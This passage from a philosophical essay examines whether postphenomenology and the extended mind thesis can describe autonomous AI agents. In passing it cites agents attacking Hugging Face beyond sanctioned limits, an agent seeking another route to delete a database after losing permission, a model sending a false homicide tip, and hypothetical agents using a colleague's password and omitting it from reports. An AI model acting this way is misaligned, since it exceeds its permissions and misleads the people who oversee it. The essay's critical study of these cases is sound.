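Still, two parties can be in conflict without either being pure. Sisters who grew up in the same house can fight over the inheritance. Pavanini's alternative, constitutive technicity, is the view that technology helped make humans what they are. It may well describe the baker better, but it doesn't bring her and the agent any closer to agreeing on what the program is for.

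### Technologies as a third party

The philosophers Dmytro Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati want to give technologies more independence than Verbeek does. They see a contradiction in postphenomenology, whose supporters grant that technologies have their own intentionality but define technologies by their relations to people. In postphenomenology's diagrams, the device is always attached to the person or to the world. Mykhailov and Liberati would make the device a third pole, alongside the person and the world.

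They draw on Husserl's late work on passivity, which for an object means being active without a person doing anything. A red apple on a table, for instance, tempts someone to take a bite. Their main technological example is deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve symptoms such as the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Some newer systems monitor the brain for abnormal signals and respond with electrical pulses, all without the patient noticing.

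Mykhailov and Liberati are right to look at what machines do when nobody is paying attention, but their concept is too broad for the question about agents. It also covers the apple, which has no other way of getting eaten to turn to if someone puts a lid on the fruit bowl.

Their medical example is more useful, because it raises a difficulty for hybrid intentionality. They cite a patient who became so confident of her strength after treatment that she tried to lift a large pool table and was nearly disabled for life. The implant may have been regulating her symptoms just as its makers intended. Even a device inside a patient's body can regulate what it is meant to regulate without doing what is good for her, and Verbeek's slash gives us no way to express this.

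In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anna Puzio of the University of Twente looks beyond the single user and device. Puzio draws on actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which anything that affects what happens can count as an actor. Puzio's network for a language model includes human workers, technology companies and the environment. Users tend to forget the model's material side, which includes the conditions of its production and its effects on their bodies.

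A network leaves more room for conflict than a composite does, because we don't expect all its members to have the same goals. A data centre and the town that objects to its water use belong to the same network, and rival political parties belong to the same culture. Puzio's description of language models as "part of us, our culture, our time" may therefore support the continuity thesis less than it seems to.

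Verbeek (2024) has said more recently that AI unsettles the concepts people use to think about it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Philosophical Disruption*, the announcement of his January 2024 online lecture for the University of Hamburg, he asks what "agency" and "responsibility" mean "when artificial agents are entering society", and what "the humane" can still mean when AI systems become an intrinsic part of human actions and decisions. An agent that enters society sounds like a newcomer, while an intrinsic part of human action sounds like the composite of 2008. AI systems can be both, but people need things from a newcomer that they don't need from a part of themselves, such as a way to find out what it is trying to do.

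His practical proposal is "guidance ethics", in which people reflect on ethics from the bottom up as a technology is designed, introduced and used. The baker's ten spare orders would be a small example of what such reflection might produce. They would help her because they allow for the possibility that the agent is aiming at something else.

### Depending on people and working against them

A relational account of agency specific to AI agents appeared in 2026. *Behind the Paper*, the author's summary of an article in *AI and Ethics*, rejects the choice between AI as a tool and AI as an autonomous actor. It argues that an agent's initiative is "enabled, bounded, and interpreted" by the people who design and supervise it and by the institutions that deploy it. It assesses a particular case by how much initiative the system takes, how far its decisions reach, who oversees it and who is responsible.

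These are good questions to ask about the July attack. OpenAI gave the agents their initiative and meant to limit their decisions to the target software. Its oversight failed to prevent days of unsanctioned messages, and OpenAI remained responsible throughout. But "bounded" can mean either that people have set limits or that the limits hold, and in July the agents were bounded only in the first sense.

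*Behind the Paper* allows for weak governance, so it could describe what happened in July as bad delegation. That description would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out what the agents were trying to do. If prisoners tunnel out of a badly run jail, an inquiry should examine the management, but the next governor also needs to know that the prisoners were digging.

Some critics of AI alarm put more weight on physical dependence. In September 2026 a group of Dutch researchers wrote to the magazine Vrij Nederland about Alexander Klöpping, a technology commentator who had talked on television about AI wiping out humanity. They argued that an agent, however advanced, always depends on ordinary infrastructure that people can control, such as other software and a network connection. They also noted that Klöpping had described a loss of control while also saying that OpenAI stopped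 the experiment once it found out.

The researchers are right that agents' dependence on people gives people power over them, but it doesn't rule out agents working against people. Two parties can counter each other's moves even if neither could manage alone. During a strike, workers depend on the company for wages and the company depends on them for output, and each side uses the other's dependence to put pressure on it. A tenant can take her landlord to court while living in his building.

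Dependence can even create conflict. An agent that needs a network connection to finish its task has a reason to keep the connection, which puts it at odds with anyone who wants to cut it off. The agent's dependence also gives people a way to end the conflict, as long as they know about it and can do without what the agent provides. The baker can delete her program in a second, but first she has to notice that her new customers are paying nothing for delivery.

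## Whether an AI agent is a quasi-other or something more

The baker might have checked her program sooner if she had thought of the agent as she would a new employee, who could be cutting corners. An AI agent seems to fit most obviously into Ihde's alterity relation, in which a person deals with a technology as a quasi-other. But Mykhailov (2025), introducing seven papers in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, describes the classical notion of alterity as "under pressure" because AI systems may be quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier technologies.

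### What "quasi" means

Ihde's quasi-others, such as the spinning top and the cash machine, tend to share two features, which Kanemitsu (2019), in *The robot as other*, follows Verbeek in calling independence and interaction. A music box has a little independence, because it seems to play by itself. Some automata have both features, because they also seem to respond to the people around them. A technology can be a quasi-other if a person experiences it as independent and responsive, even if it is neither. The relation can also be entirely one-sided. A man who pleads with his car on a cold morning treats it as a quasi-other, although nothing in the car responds to pleading.

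Ihde called technologies only "quasi-others" partly because they don't behave as animals do. In his example, a spirited horse refuses to run into a wall, and Verbeek adds that a horse may rear when a rabbit crosses its path. A rider has to consider what the horse might care about, which a driver doesn't have to do with a car.

Ihde also saw that a machine's otherness may not last. Kanemitsu quotes a 2009 passage about a robot in a Japanese department store that told customers where to find things. Ihde related to the robot itself at first, but he thought it would probably become just an amusing way of directing him to something else. The relation would then turn back into a hermeneutic one, in which a customer who wants an umbrella thinks about umbrellas rather than the robot, as someone reading a thermometer thinks about the weather.

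Being "more than a quasi-other" could mean two things. The first is ethical: an other is someone we can wrong. *On Technical Alterity* (Schick, 2022) asks whether technical objects can become others in this sense, by analogy with the ethics of Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who thought that ethics begins when another person makes a claim on us. The second is practical: an other is a party that may pursue something we don't want and adjust when we try to stop it.

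An "other" can mean something people have obligations to, or something that responds to their actions with its own. A horse is an other in both senses, so Ihde's comparison to a horse doesn't separate them. A chess program is an other only in the second sense, because it counters its opponent's moves but nobody owes it anything. The discontinuity objection requires only that an AI agent be an other in the second sense.

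### An agent that nobody is facing

Ihde's formula for the alterity relation, human → technology (world), starts with a person because the relation describes how a technology appears to someone. The formula fits the owner of the broken website while she is typing instructions to her agent, but not at three in the morning, when she is asleep and nobody fills the human position. For the same reason, the alterity relation can't describe the messages that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack sent one another.

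Verbeek's idea of "immersion", as Kanemitsu reports it, comes closer. In this relation, people live in surroundings that react intelligently to their presence, as when a room adjusts its lights to whoever walks in. This goes beyond Ihde's background relation, in which a device such as a refrigerator runs the same way whoever is in the kitchen. But unlike the immersive room, the agent continues its repairs even when there is nobody to react to.

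The brackets around "world" in Ihde's formula, which mean that the rest of the world recedes, cause a different problem with agents. A video game player can harmlessly forget the room, but the world an agent's owner forgets would include the server that the agent is about to change, which the owner most needs to watch.

Kanemitsu retells a story, from a Japanese book about robots, that shows what the brackets leave out. An elderly woman in a park holds a tiny robot in her arms, shows it the cherry blossoms and tells it, "Beautiful." She treats the robot as a companion that can look at what she is looking at, which is a large part of treating something as another being. An agent that runs overnight does deal with things in the world, but its owner isn't looking at them with it.

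Other people may encounter the agent while its owner sleeps. Suppose an engineer at another company sees in her logs that somebody tried forty passwords in a minute and then moved to a different login page. She is reading a screen, which is a hermeneutic relation, but what she reads makes her think of an opponent. She doesn't know if the opponent is a person or a program, and for the next hour it makes little difference to her. Similarly, a police officer who believed Claude Haiku 4.5's false homicide tip would have experienced the sender as an actual witness rather than a quasi-other. Whether people experience an agent as a quasi-other therefore depends partly on what they know about it.

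Penttilä and Mertanen, whose 2025 critique of alterity Mykhailov cites, think the fault lies in Ihde's account itself. They argue that Ihde subtly, and perhaps unintentionally, makes a technology's otherness depend on the person experiencing it. This conflicts with postphenomenology's principle that people and technologies take shape through their relations. They also think it keeps postphenomenology from dealing fully with ethics.

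Agents strengthen their objection. If a person's experience is what makes an agent an other, then the agent stops being one when she falls asleep, even though it does most of its work after that. Giving the technology a larger role in the relation would help describe a robot in the room with her, but it is less clear how this would help describe a machine working in an empty room, where there is no relation of the kind Ihde meant.

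### Where a chatbot's otherness comes from

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, begin with an awkward fact for postphenomenologists. Ihde insisted that technologies shape experience through their material form, yet people used ChatGPT on the laptops and phones they already had. The interface was new. Users of earlier programs built on GPT-2 and GPT-3 typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. In 2022 ChatGPT came with a chat interface, so people could write to it as they wrote to their friends.

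Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann call this an "active user interface". They think it works because people have spent decades talking to one another through telephones, emails and messaging apps. Users keep these habits when there is no other person in the chat, so they greet ChatGPT, ask it things politely and may feel like thanking it. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann call the resulting pattern of use "machinic embodiment stability". In their view, users know that ChatGPT is only a quasi-other, and knowing this helps them carry on when an answer makes no sense.

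This account of chatbots is persuasive. If the chat window produces much of the otherness, then removing the window removes that otherness without changing the model's abilities. Engineers do roughly this when they run a language model as an agent in a loop overnight, where it can take several hundred actions without anyone encountering it.

A machine can also seem to have a goal but be able to do very little about it by itself. Kanemitsu describes the Sociable Trash Box, a Japanese robot that can't pick up litter. It uses movements and sounds to show children that it is after the litter, and the children pick it up. The overnight agent can do a great deal by itself, yet people may not notice it at all. How much a machine seems like another being is therefore a poor measure of whether it could work against someone.

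A study of a companion chatbot called Day, reported in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The paper proposes that researchers ask "How did it feel?" as well as "How well did it perform?" In the study, people chatted with Day for a month, then reread their conversations and looked at excerpts from other people's. Finally, they saw how Day worked, including the profiles it kept of them and the goals it had for each conversation.

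After a month of daily use, 11 of the 22 participants said that Day, a chatbot whose designers had given it goals, had its own agenda. The other 11 may not have noticed its goals, or may have thought of them as the designers'. After seeing how Day worked, all 22 reinterpreted what had happened, though they still said things like "Day wanted depth".

Yun and colleagues conclude that knowledge doesn't simply overwrite experience. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution in both directions. People may still feel that a chatbot wants something after they learn how it works, and they may not feel that a program wants anything even when it is pursuing a goal at their expense. In a related study, a participant said that Day seemed like a person, but that in the background "Day was taking notes". The alterity relation describes the impression of a person but not the note-taking.

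### Arrows that point at people

Several philosophers have revised the alterity relation for newer machines. Kanemitsu adds a third feature, influence, and calls a robot that has it an "another-other". He grants that a robot's independence and interaction are only apparent, but thinks its influence on people is real. One of his examples is Kaspar, a child-sized robot that helps autistic children practise social responses. Another is PARO, which responds to touch and to its own name, and which carers use with people who have dementia.

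A reviewer objected that cars influence people too, since a driver goes to a petrol station when the fuel gauge flashes. Kanemitsu replies that the driver expects and wants this, whereas another-others can behave unexpectedly and change how people act. The reply is reasonable, but a machine can have this kind of influence without having a goal. Kaspar's words, for example, are pre-programmed, and a child may still learn a great deal from them.

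Wellner makes a more thorough revision. In Ihde's diagrams the arrow of intentionality starts from the person. Wellner thinks AI systems have a much stronger directedness than older technologies, and therefore turns the arrow around so that it points at her. Wellner also replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset", because an AI system deals with the world through data. Each of Ihde's four relations then has a counterpart:

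| Ihde's relation | Wellner's counterpart | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Algorithmic bodily relation | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | A gate that scans a traveller's face |
| Hermeneutic | Maximum opacity | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | A news feed |
| Alterity | "Her" | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | A chatbot or autocomplete |
| Background | Background collection | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | Software that analyses browsing history |

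This revision adds the arrow from technology to human that Ritter found missing. Wellner's two examples show why it is useful, since in both the software pushes writers toward wording they didn't set out to use. When Gmail users typed that they were meeting an investor next week, the software suggested asking "Do you want to meet him?" and never offered "her". In Hebrew, WhatsApp often suggests changing a woman's verbs to the masculine form, and she has to reject the suggestion if she wants to write about herself correctly.

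Wellner calls this "relegation", a kind of delegation that technology imposes on users who cannot resist it. The WhatsApp example suggests that they can resist, one word at a time. For agents, the important question is how the technology responds to that resistance. If she rejects the male form a hundred times, the autocomplete may suggest it again, but it won't look for another way to get it into her message. If she locks an agent out of a folder, it might look for another way in. The reversed arrow is the same in both cases because it shows only that the technology is directed at her, not how it responds when she resists.

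Background collection fits the overnight agent better than anything on Ihde's list. Wellner puts the user in brackets because the user has become the least important element in the transaction, while the algorithm analyses the data. With "website" in place of "dataset", the formula describes the agent's work at three in the morning quite well. But the arrow then has to stand for both analysing something and changing it, so an agent that only reads the user's database would have the same formula as one that deletes it.

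In a footnote, Wellner says that because of its directedness AI might be "a risk in and of itself" and not only a means of transmitting an outside risk. The footnote comes closer to the discontinuity objection than the formulas do, since they are based mostly on feeds, chatbots, and software that ranks or monitors people. Wellner wants regulation to ensure that people and AI cooperate and that AI's directedness doesn't dominate. To enforce such a rule, regulators would have to find out what a system does when people try to redirect it.

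### Machines that interpret

Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, revise Ihde's hermeneutic relation instead. When the liquid in a thermometer expands, a person works out what this means. In their view, ChatGPT does some of the interpreting itself, because it has to work out what a prompt means, relate it to what it learned in training, and adapt the answer to the person who asked. The user then interprets something the machine has already interpreted. They claim only that ChatGPT makes some kind of sense of text, not that it understands language as people do.

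Some of their evidence is weak. They asked ChatGPT for a dataset of its users' prompts, and it refused. They then asked for a fake dataset, and it wrote a different one each time they made the request. They take this as a sign of creative ability with meaning, but a simple program that shuffles stock phrases could also produce a new list each time. Their better argument is that ChatGPT does many tasks it could hardly do without registering what the user wants.

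They also answer the objection that ChatGPT has no senses by pointing out that scholars learn much of what they know by reading in small rooms, and nobody doubts that scholars interpret. An agent strengthens their case because it can run a command and get the result, which ChatGPT could not do in the uses they studied. They discount ChatGPT's statements that it has no true understanding because people shaped how it describes itself. By the same reasoning, a model's claim that it does understand would be no better evidence.

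What an agent does depends heavily on how it interprets its situation. The agent that lost its permission to delete an old database interpreted the error message as an ordinary fault and looked for another way to delete it. If it had interpreted the message as a refusal, it could have stopped and asked. A thermometer can give a false reading, but it can't make this kind of mistake. So agents can come into conflict with people through misunderstanding alone, and better interpretation would prevent some of these conflicts.

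It would not prevent all of them, since many of the July agents interpreted their limits correctly and attacked Hugging Face anyway. An account of interpretation covers how an agent understands an instruction, but not what the agent then does.

Hongladarom and van der Vaeren study ordinary people typing prompts into ChatGPT, and in a footnote they set aside prompts that come from bots. This limit matters for large teams of agents, where most prompts come from other agents.

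### Chatbots and agents in the literature

This limit is typical. According to Mykhailov's summaries, four of the seven papers in the 2024–25 collection are about language models that people talk to or write with, covering ChatGPT as an interpreter, ChatGPT's interface, AI and collective memory, and AI as a writing tool. The other three are about regulation, technology's part in forming humans, and AI breakdowns. None of the summaries mentions an agent that works unattended. *ChatGPT als Quasi-Anderer* (Weydner-Volkmann and Gerlek, 2025) is also about a chatbot.

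In his paper on breakdowns, Luca Possati argues that postphenomenologists have neglected errors and anomalies, which can reveal a technology's limits. But an agent that gets around a restriction hasn't broken down the way a frozen laptop has, and it may be working very well toward something its user doesn't want.

The 2026 work by Yun and colleagues comes a little closer to agents, since one of its three studies looks at software engineers who use them. Ten junior engineers debugged code with access to Cursor, an AI coding agent, and five senior engineers then reviewed the code and the juniors' instructions to the AI. The researchers call the agent a "quasi-coworker" because it can now make decisions about a company's software without anyone spelling them out. This raised questions about accountability and credit that hadn't come up with the companion chatbot. Still, the engineers were at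 their desks while the agent worked.

Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, describes a shift "from embodiment to alterity to ambient intelligence" as people stop typing and start speaking to machines. The last stage is close to Ihde's background relation. Hua's more useful point for agents is that as AI makes documents easier to produce, judging their quality becomes the scarce work. Hua argues that people learn to judge contracts by drafting them, so a junior lawyer who has only ever checked AI drafts may be unable to check them well.

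In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) reject the picture of an algorithm as a bounded, autonomous, agent-like thing that acts on people from outside. They examine the trend of asking ChatGPT to describe its user. One man found that the result sounded like him without being about him. Users correct these portraits, joke about them and compare them online, where some discover that other users received much the same compliments. A portrait's meaning emerges from all this activity and could not be found by inspecting ChatGPT's code.

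Longo and Kudina are right about the portraits. But ChatGPT produces a portrait only when somebody asks for one, so the case could hardly have shown a machine acting against anyone. Another of their examples fits their view less well. They mention drivers who learned to "game" Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares at busy times, without ever seeing the algorithm. The drivers understood the system through use, as Longo and Kudina say, but they also understood it as having a different aim from theirs.

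Between them, the collection as Mykhailov summarises it and these three papers from 2026 contain one empirical study of AI agents, in which people worked alongside them. This school studies experience, and chatbots give people plenty of it to describe, so the emphasis on chatbots isn't surprising. But it means the revisions to Ihde's scheme are mostly about conversation.

### What a new relation would have to do

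Postphenomenologists disagree about how many kinds of human-technology relation to distinguish. Nørskov, in *Revisiting Ihde's fourfold "technological relationships"*, argues for fewer, treating alterity and background relations as mixtures of embodiment and hermeneutic relations, while Kanemitsu, Verbeek and Wellner argue for more. A longer list may well be useful for describing experience. Chatting with a language model is unlike getting money from a cash machine, and Wellner's "Her" marks that difference.

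We can't determine whether an agent will work against its user by adding more relations to the list. Suppose the website's owner tries two agents on two similar nights. Each repairs the site and leaves her the same report. Neither encounters a locked folder. If they had, the first would have stopped and left her a question, and the second would have used a colleague's password. Her experience of the two agents is identical, so any relation that depends only on her experience must be identical too, even if its arrows are reversed.

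A postphenomenologist could answer that relations develop over time. After fifty nights she would probably notice that one agent asks questions and the other doesn't, much as the Uber drivers came to understand surge pricing. This is a good answer for small matters. But the drivers learned by trying things and watching how the system responded, which is closer to running an experiment than to describing how the system felt to use. She can also learn only from what she sees, and an agent may use a password without mentioning it in its report. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of her customer records, would do too much damage for her to learn by trial and error.

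Ihde might fairly have replied that he never set out to predict what machines would do. The most sensible option, then, is for philosophers to keep his four relations, add to them where people have new experiences, and stop expecting an account of experience to show whether agents differ in kind from older technologies. Finding that out requires changing an agent's circumstances and observing what it does.

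Blok, in *Ecological Hermeneutic Phenomenology*, also thinks that AI has shown postphenomenology to be insufficient, but for a different reason. Blok objects that postphenomenology concentrates on single artefacts and neglects people's political, economic and environmental involvement. A wider view would help explain why a company sold her the second agent, but she could not use it to tell which agent she had.

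An account of experience can still help explain why people misjudge agents. The owner of the website gives her instructions in a chat window, which she has used for years to talk with friends and colleagues. In the morning she reads a tidy report. Neither experience prompts her to ask what happened in between. The baker also got a result from her agent that looked like good news.

Designers could change what such people see. Yun and colleagues suggest "prompt-and-code reviews", in which a reviewer sees the history of instructions to an AI alongside the code it produced. They also propose interfaces that let users inspect a system's workings when they want to, without always showing them the details. For an overnight agent, the most useful record would list each time something blocked it and what it did next. Software outside the agent would have to keep that record, because an agent that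 had taken a shortcut might not report it. The agent's owner would also need to know enough about servers to recognise a shortcut, and, as Hua warns, she may never learn that if an agent has always done the repairs.

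## Whether an autonomous agent can be part of a person's mind

The website's owner also keeps a paper notebook of suppliers' names and unfinished ideas. Some philosophers would say that the notebook is part of her mind. If the agent that repairs her site could be part of her mind too, it would be as odd to ask whether the agent might work against her as to ask whether her memory might.

### Otto's notebook

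The extended mind thesis holds that things outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind when they are connected to it in the right way. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose and press the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit at all, so turning it on the screen replaces some of the thinking they would otherwise do in their heads. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

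Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. They say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

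The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in this argument. The first is that processing outside the brain can be part of a person's mind. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can be outside the brain. Both claims matter for AI agents, which store information and also use it.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook a good candidate for holding Otto's beliefs:

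1. *Constant use.* Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. *Easy access.* He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. *Automatic endorsement.* He accepts what he reads there without stopping to check it.
4. *Past endorsement.* The information is there because he once consciously accepted it.

They call the fourth condition "arguable", because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

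They also thought other people could qualify. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and a secretary or an accountant might hold others, provided that the customer trusts them, relies on them and can reach them. A secretary has goals of her own, which may include finding another job, so the thesis allowed from the beginning that something with its own goals could be part of somebody else's mind. It gives little support to the premise that whatever helps to form us can't also have goals of its own.

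### The four conditions and the overnight agent

Otto's notebook easily passes the test of constant use, because he checks it before he acts. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers doubted that the Internet would pass, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That now describes many people who use a chat assistant. The website's owner may run her agent every night, but she doesn't use it as Otto uses his notebook, because the agent acts overnight without her checking anything.

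The notebook is easy to consult, except in the shower or the dark, and so is a chat assistant while its service is running. An agent's owner can read its morning report in a minute, but what the agent learned along the way is in a log of several hundred actions that she may not understand. Clark and Chalmers say they would hesitate to credit someone with a belief that she could recover only with a psychotherapist's help. An owner who needs an engineer to interpret her agent's log is in much the same position.

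The condition of automatic endorsement causes trouble for the chat assistant, because the more carefully a user checks its answers, the less it counts as part of her mind. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a possible solution in Clark's idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits that keep delegated thinking from damaging a person's own. Perhaps she can test the assistant thoroughly at first, then trust it with occasional checks. With the agent, she has nothing to endorse until morning. If she then accepts the sentence "the site is working", she has endorsed the result but not the steps that led to it.

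Of the three, only the notebook clearly meets the condition of past endorsement, because Otto wrote the entries himself. A chat assistant mostly produces sentences its user has never seen, although it may also store things she told it. The agent's owner endorsed the goal of a working website but not the use of a colleague's password, which might have horrified her.

An unattended agent therefore does badly on all four conditions, but these are conditions for holding beliefs, and an agent mostly acts. The parity principle seems to support counting those actions as part of the owner's thinking. People sometimes go to bed with a problem and wake up with the answer, and nobody doubts that their own brains did the work. If the owner's brain had found the faulty line of code overnight, we would call that unconscious thinking, and the same description seems to apply when the agent finds it.

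Clark and Chalmers' account of coupling suggests an answer. In their cases, a person and an outside thing affect each other and jointly govern what the person does, so she becomes less capable if she loses the thing. Otto's notebook does nothing without him, but if the website's owner died at midnight, her agent would go on repairing the site until morning. The agent's work also differs from her brain's overnight work, which would leave her with an idea she could drop at breakfast. By then, the agent would already have changed the server.

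The agent is more like Otto than like his notebook in that it relies on its own notes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's external storage, such as logs of past interactions, to a notebook.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could itself be an extended system. They connected one to a database of passages from 58 of Clark's publications. When someone typed a question, separate software found the most relevant passages and added them to the question. They named the result Digital Andy and concluded that it was not an extended system. An agent may come slightly closer than Digital Andy, because it writes its own notes and can choose when to read them. But if an agent is an extended system in its own right, like Otto with his notebook, it's hard to see how it could also be part of a person's mind.

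### AI extenders and the reply from Bologna

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) apply the extended mind thesis to AI, but only to systems that are not autonomous. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body that a person couples with to improve her thinking, and whose benefit she loses entirely when it is gone. Sometimes she is left worse off than before she used it, because her own ability has weakened.

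AI extenders are in the middle of a continuum from externalised to internalised work. A person externalises work when she is only loosely connected to the system and it does the whole job, as when she gives a program a novel and collects the finished translation. She internalises the work when she absorbs the system's method and no longer needs the system, for example by studying the program's elegant phrases until she can produce them herself.

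The middle case is a translator who uses the program regularly, learns where it goes wrong and corrects it as she works. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write this case as A[E], meaning a person A extended by a system E, and use A + E when the two merely work together. They say the system's lack of autonomy is "crucial" to calling this case an extension rather than a collaboration.

By this account, the overnight agent is in the same category as the translated novel. Only the requirement of close coupling excludes it from the definition of an extender. The site stays broken if the agent disappears, but that doesn't make the agent part of the person's mind, any more than a plumber is part of a householder's mind because the kitchen stays flooded without one.

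Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reply that an AI system can be autonomous and still extend someone's mind, and that an extension doesn't have to improve anyone's thinking. They distinguish constitutive, complementary and substitutive relations between a person and an AI system. Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, mentions the continuing dispute over autonomy among the debates about the extended mind, and argues that philosophers urgently need to work out what AI extends, appropriates and replaces.

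The reply is convincing if autonomy means working without step-by-step instructions. A person's memory is autonomous in this sense, since it can produce a name she wasn't looking for and fail to produce the one she wants. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also weaken their own case when they mention a parent extending a child's mind, because few AI systems are as autonomous as a parent.

But even if something is part of a person's mind, not everything it does has to be. A secretary may extend her employer's memory when he asks what he is doing on Tuesday. When she negotiates a lease for him in another city, she is acting on his behalf, and if she takes a bribe from the landlord, she is acting against him. Cassinadri and Bianchini give good reason to think that autonomy doesn't disqualify a system from being part of someone's mind, but it doesn't follow that the system is still an extension while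 it is working alone. Of their three relations, substitution seems to fit the overnight agent best, and it is the hardest to distinguish from hiring someone.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) gives three criteria for distinguishing integration into a person's thinking from mere tool use: mutual adaptation, doing the same job as a mental process, and causal coupling. Two chess players also adapt to each other, and each one's moves affect the other's. So even close adaptation and coupling can't distinguish a part of someone's mind from her opponent.

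### Tools that disappear from awareness

A skilled carpenter driving a nail attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer. Philosophers call this transparency, and some think a tool must be transparent in this way to count as part of the mind. The philosopher Michael Wheeler explores what would follow from this requirement, without defending it.

One of his examples is North Sense, a small device that attaches to the chest with piercings and vibrates when the wearer faces north. An early wearer, who worked for the company behind it, said that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations even though the device was working. If he simply knew which way was north at those times, the device had become transparent.

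Biofeedback devices can make people aware of activity in their own brains. The requirement implies that a part of the brain would stop being part of the mind whenever the person noticed it, which would be strange. Wheeler suggests that a person still experiences the world through that part of her brain while she observes it, so it is transparent and visible at the same time.

Wheeler worries more about AI that works too smoothly. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise pictures of cars, then found that it misclassified some of them after changes too slight for people to see. Wheeler imagines a wearable device that uses such a network to classify situations for its wearer, who no longer notices the device. The network's odd classifications could influence how she treats people long before she realises anything is wrong. If the device also counted as part of her mind, those classifications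 would be her own unconscious beliefs, and other people might judge her for them.

He therefore recommends that designers make some smart devices noticeable. Spoken directions from a map app are a good model, because a driver can hear and question them while driving. If a device must be transparent to extend the mind, designers who follow this advice are choosing not to extend it.

A tool is transparent in Wheeler's sense only while someone is using it, so an agent can't become transparent merely by working out of sight. A carpenter busy hammering doesn't notice his hammer, but he would feel it at once if the head came loose. The owner of the overnight agent is unaware of it because she is asleep, and she wouldn't notice if it deleted her customer records.

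A tool can also be transparent without simply carrying out its user's intentions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. She may be completely absorbed in playing and feel that every stroke is hers, even though the racket predicts the stroke she intends and changes it.

### Intentions that form with a machine's help

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition" for cases where a system contributes to an intention that is still forming. They imagine someone at a conference who is about to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too something, but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it and carries on. The speaker already held the opinion, but the colleague helped complete it. A language model can do the same for a writer.

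By their definition, midtention occurs when a person takes up a system's contributions as part of her own process of intentionally creating something, and keeps some sense of being its author. It isn't enough for the person and the system to work at the same time.

They measure the "depth" of this process by how finely the two sets of contributions interleave. When people exchange finished texts or whole paragraphs with a model, as in much current use of ChatGPT, they are having a conversation. Midtention begins when they exchange single words, notes or even letters. Connections to the body or brain would go deeper still. A separate scale, "width", measures how much the system takes into account, from the last word someone typed to everything they have ever written.

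An agent that delivers a finished repair in the morning is low on the depth scale, however broad its knowledge of its owner. Even if it had read every email she ever sent, it would not be midtending anything with her, because she isn't there to adopt or reject what it does.

Feeling like the author is a less reliable guide. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo grant that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they would have written, but also out of laziness or because they fear their own version would be worse. A person may feel equally like the author in all three cases.

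With agents, though, people's sense of authorship seems to weaken about where it should, when the agent chooses what to do. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports on people who had set up AI companions that could act by themselves. One woman's companion searched a school's website after a scheduled wake-up, and she distinguished the mechanism that woke it from its choice of what to do next. People who had helped build an agent did not feel that they had fully authored its behaviour.

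### An extended mind without an extended agent

The philosopher Barbara Tomczyk argues that even if the owner's mind did extend to her agent, it wouldn't follow that whatever the agent did, she did. Tomczyk accepts that Otto's memory may extend into his notebook, but denies that Otto and the notebook together form an autonomous agent. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, had said that Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system.

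Tomczyk's main reason is that an autonomous agent has to experience itself as the source of its actions, and only Otto does that. The argument draws on later work by Chalmers, who holds that consciousness requires information to be directly available for controlling behaviour. The address in the notebook first has to pass through Otto's eyes and visual cortex, so it can be part of what he believes without being part of what he consciously experiences.

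Tomczyk also considers a crime that Otto can remember only by reading about it. It makes sense to punish Otto, but not Otto plus his notebook. Tomczyk regards this as a motive for rejecting extended agency, not a proof against it, since we might have to live with the awkward result.

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza, two philosophers who defend extended agency, think a deeply integrated device becomes part of the agent and so stops being an outside threat to her autonomy. This applies the fifth step of the continuity argument to one person, and it has the same weakness, because a device inside someone's head can still endanger her, as it did the patient who tried to lift a pool table. Tomczyk objects that a person must freely choose to take on the device, and that the decisions she makes with it remain hers.

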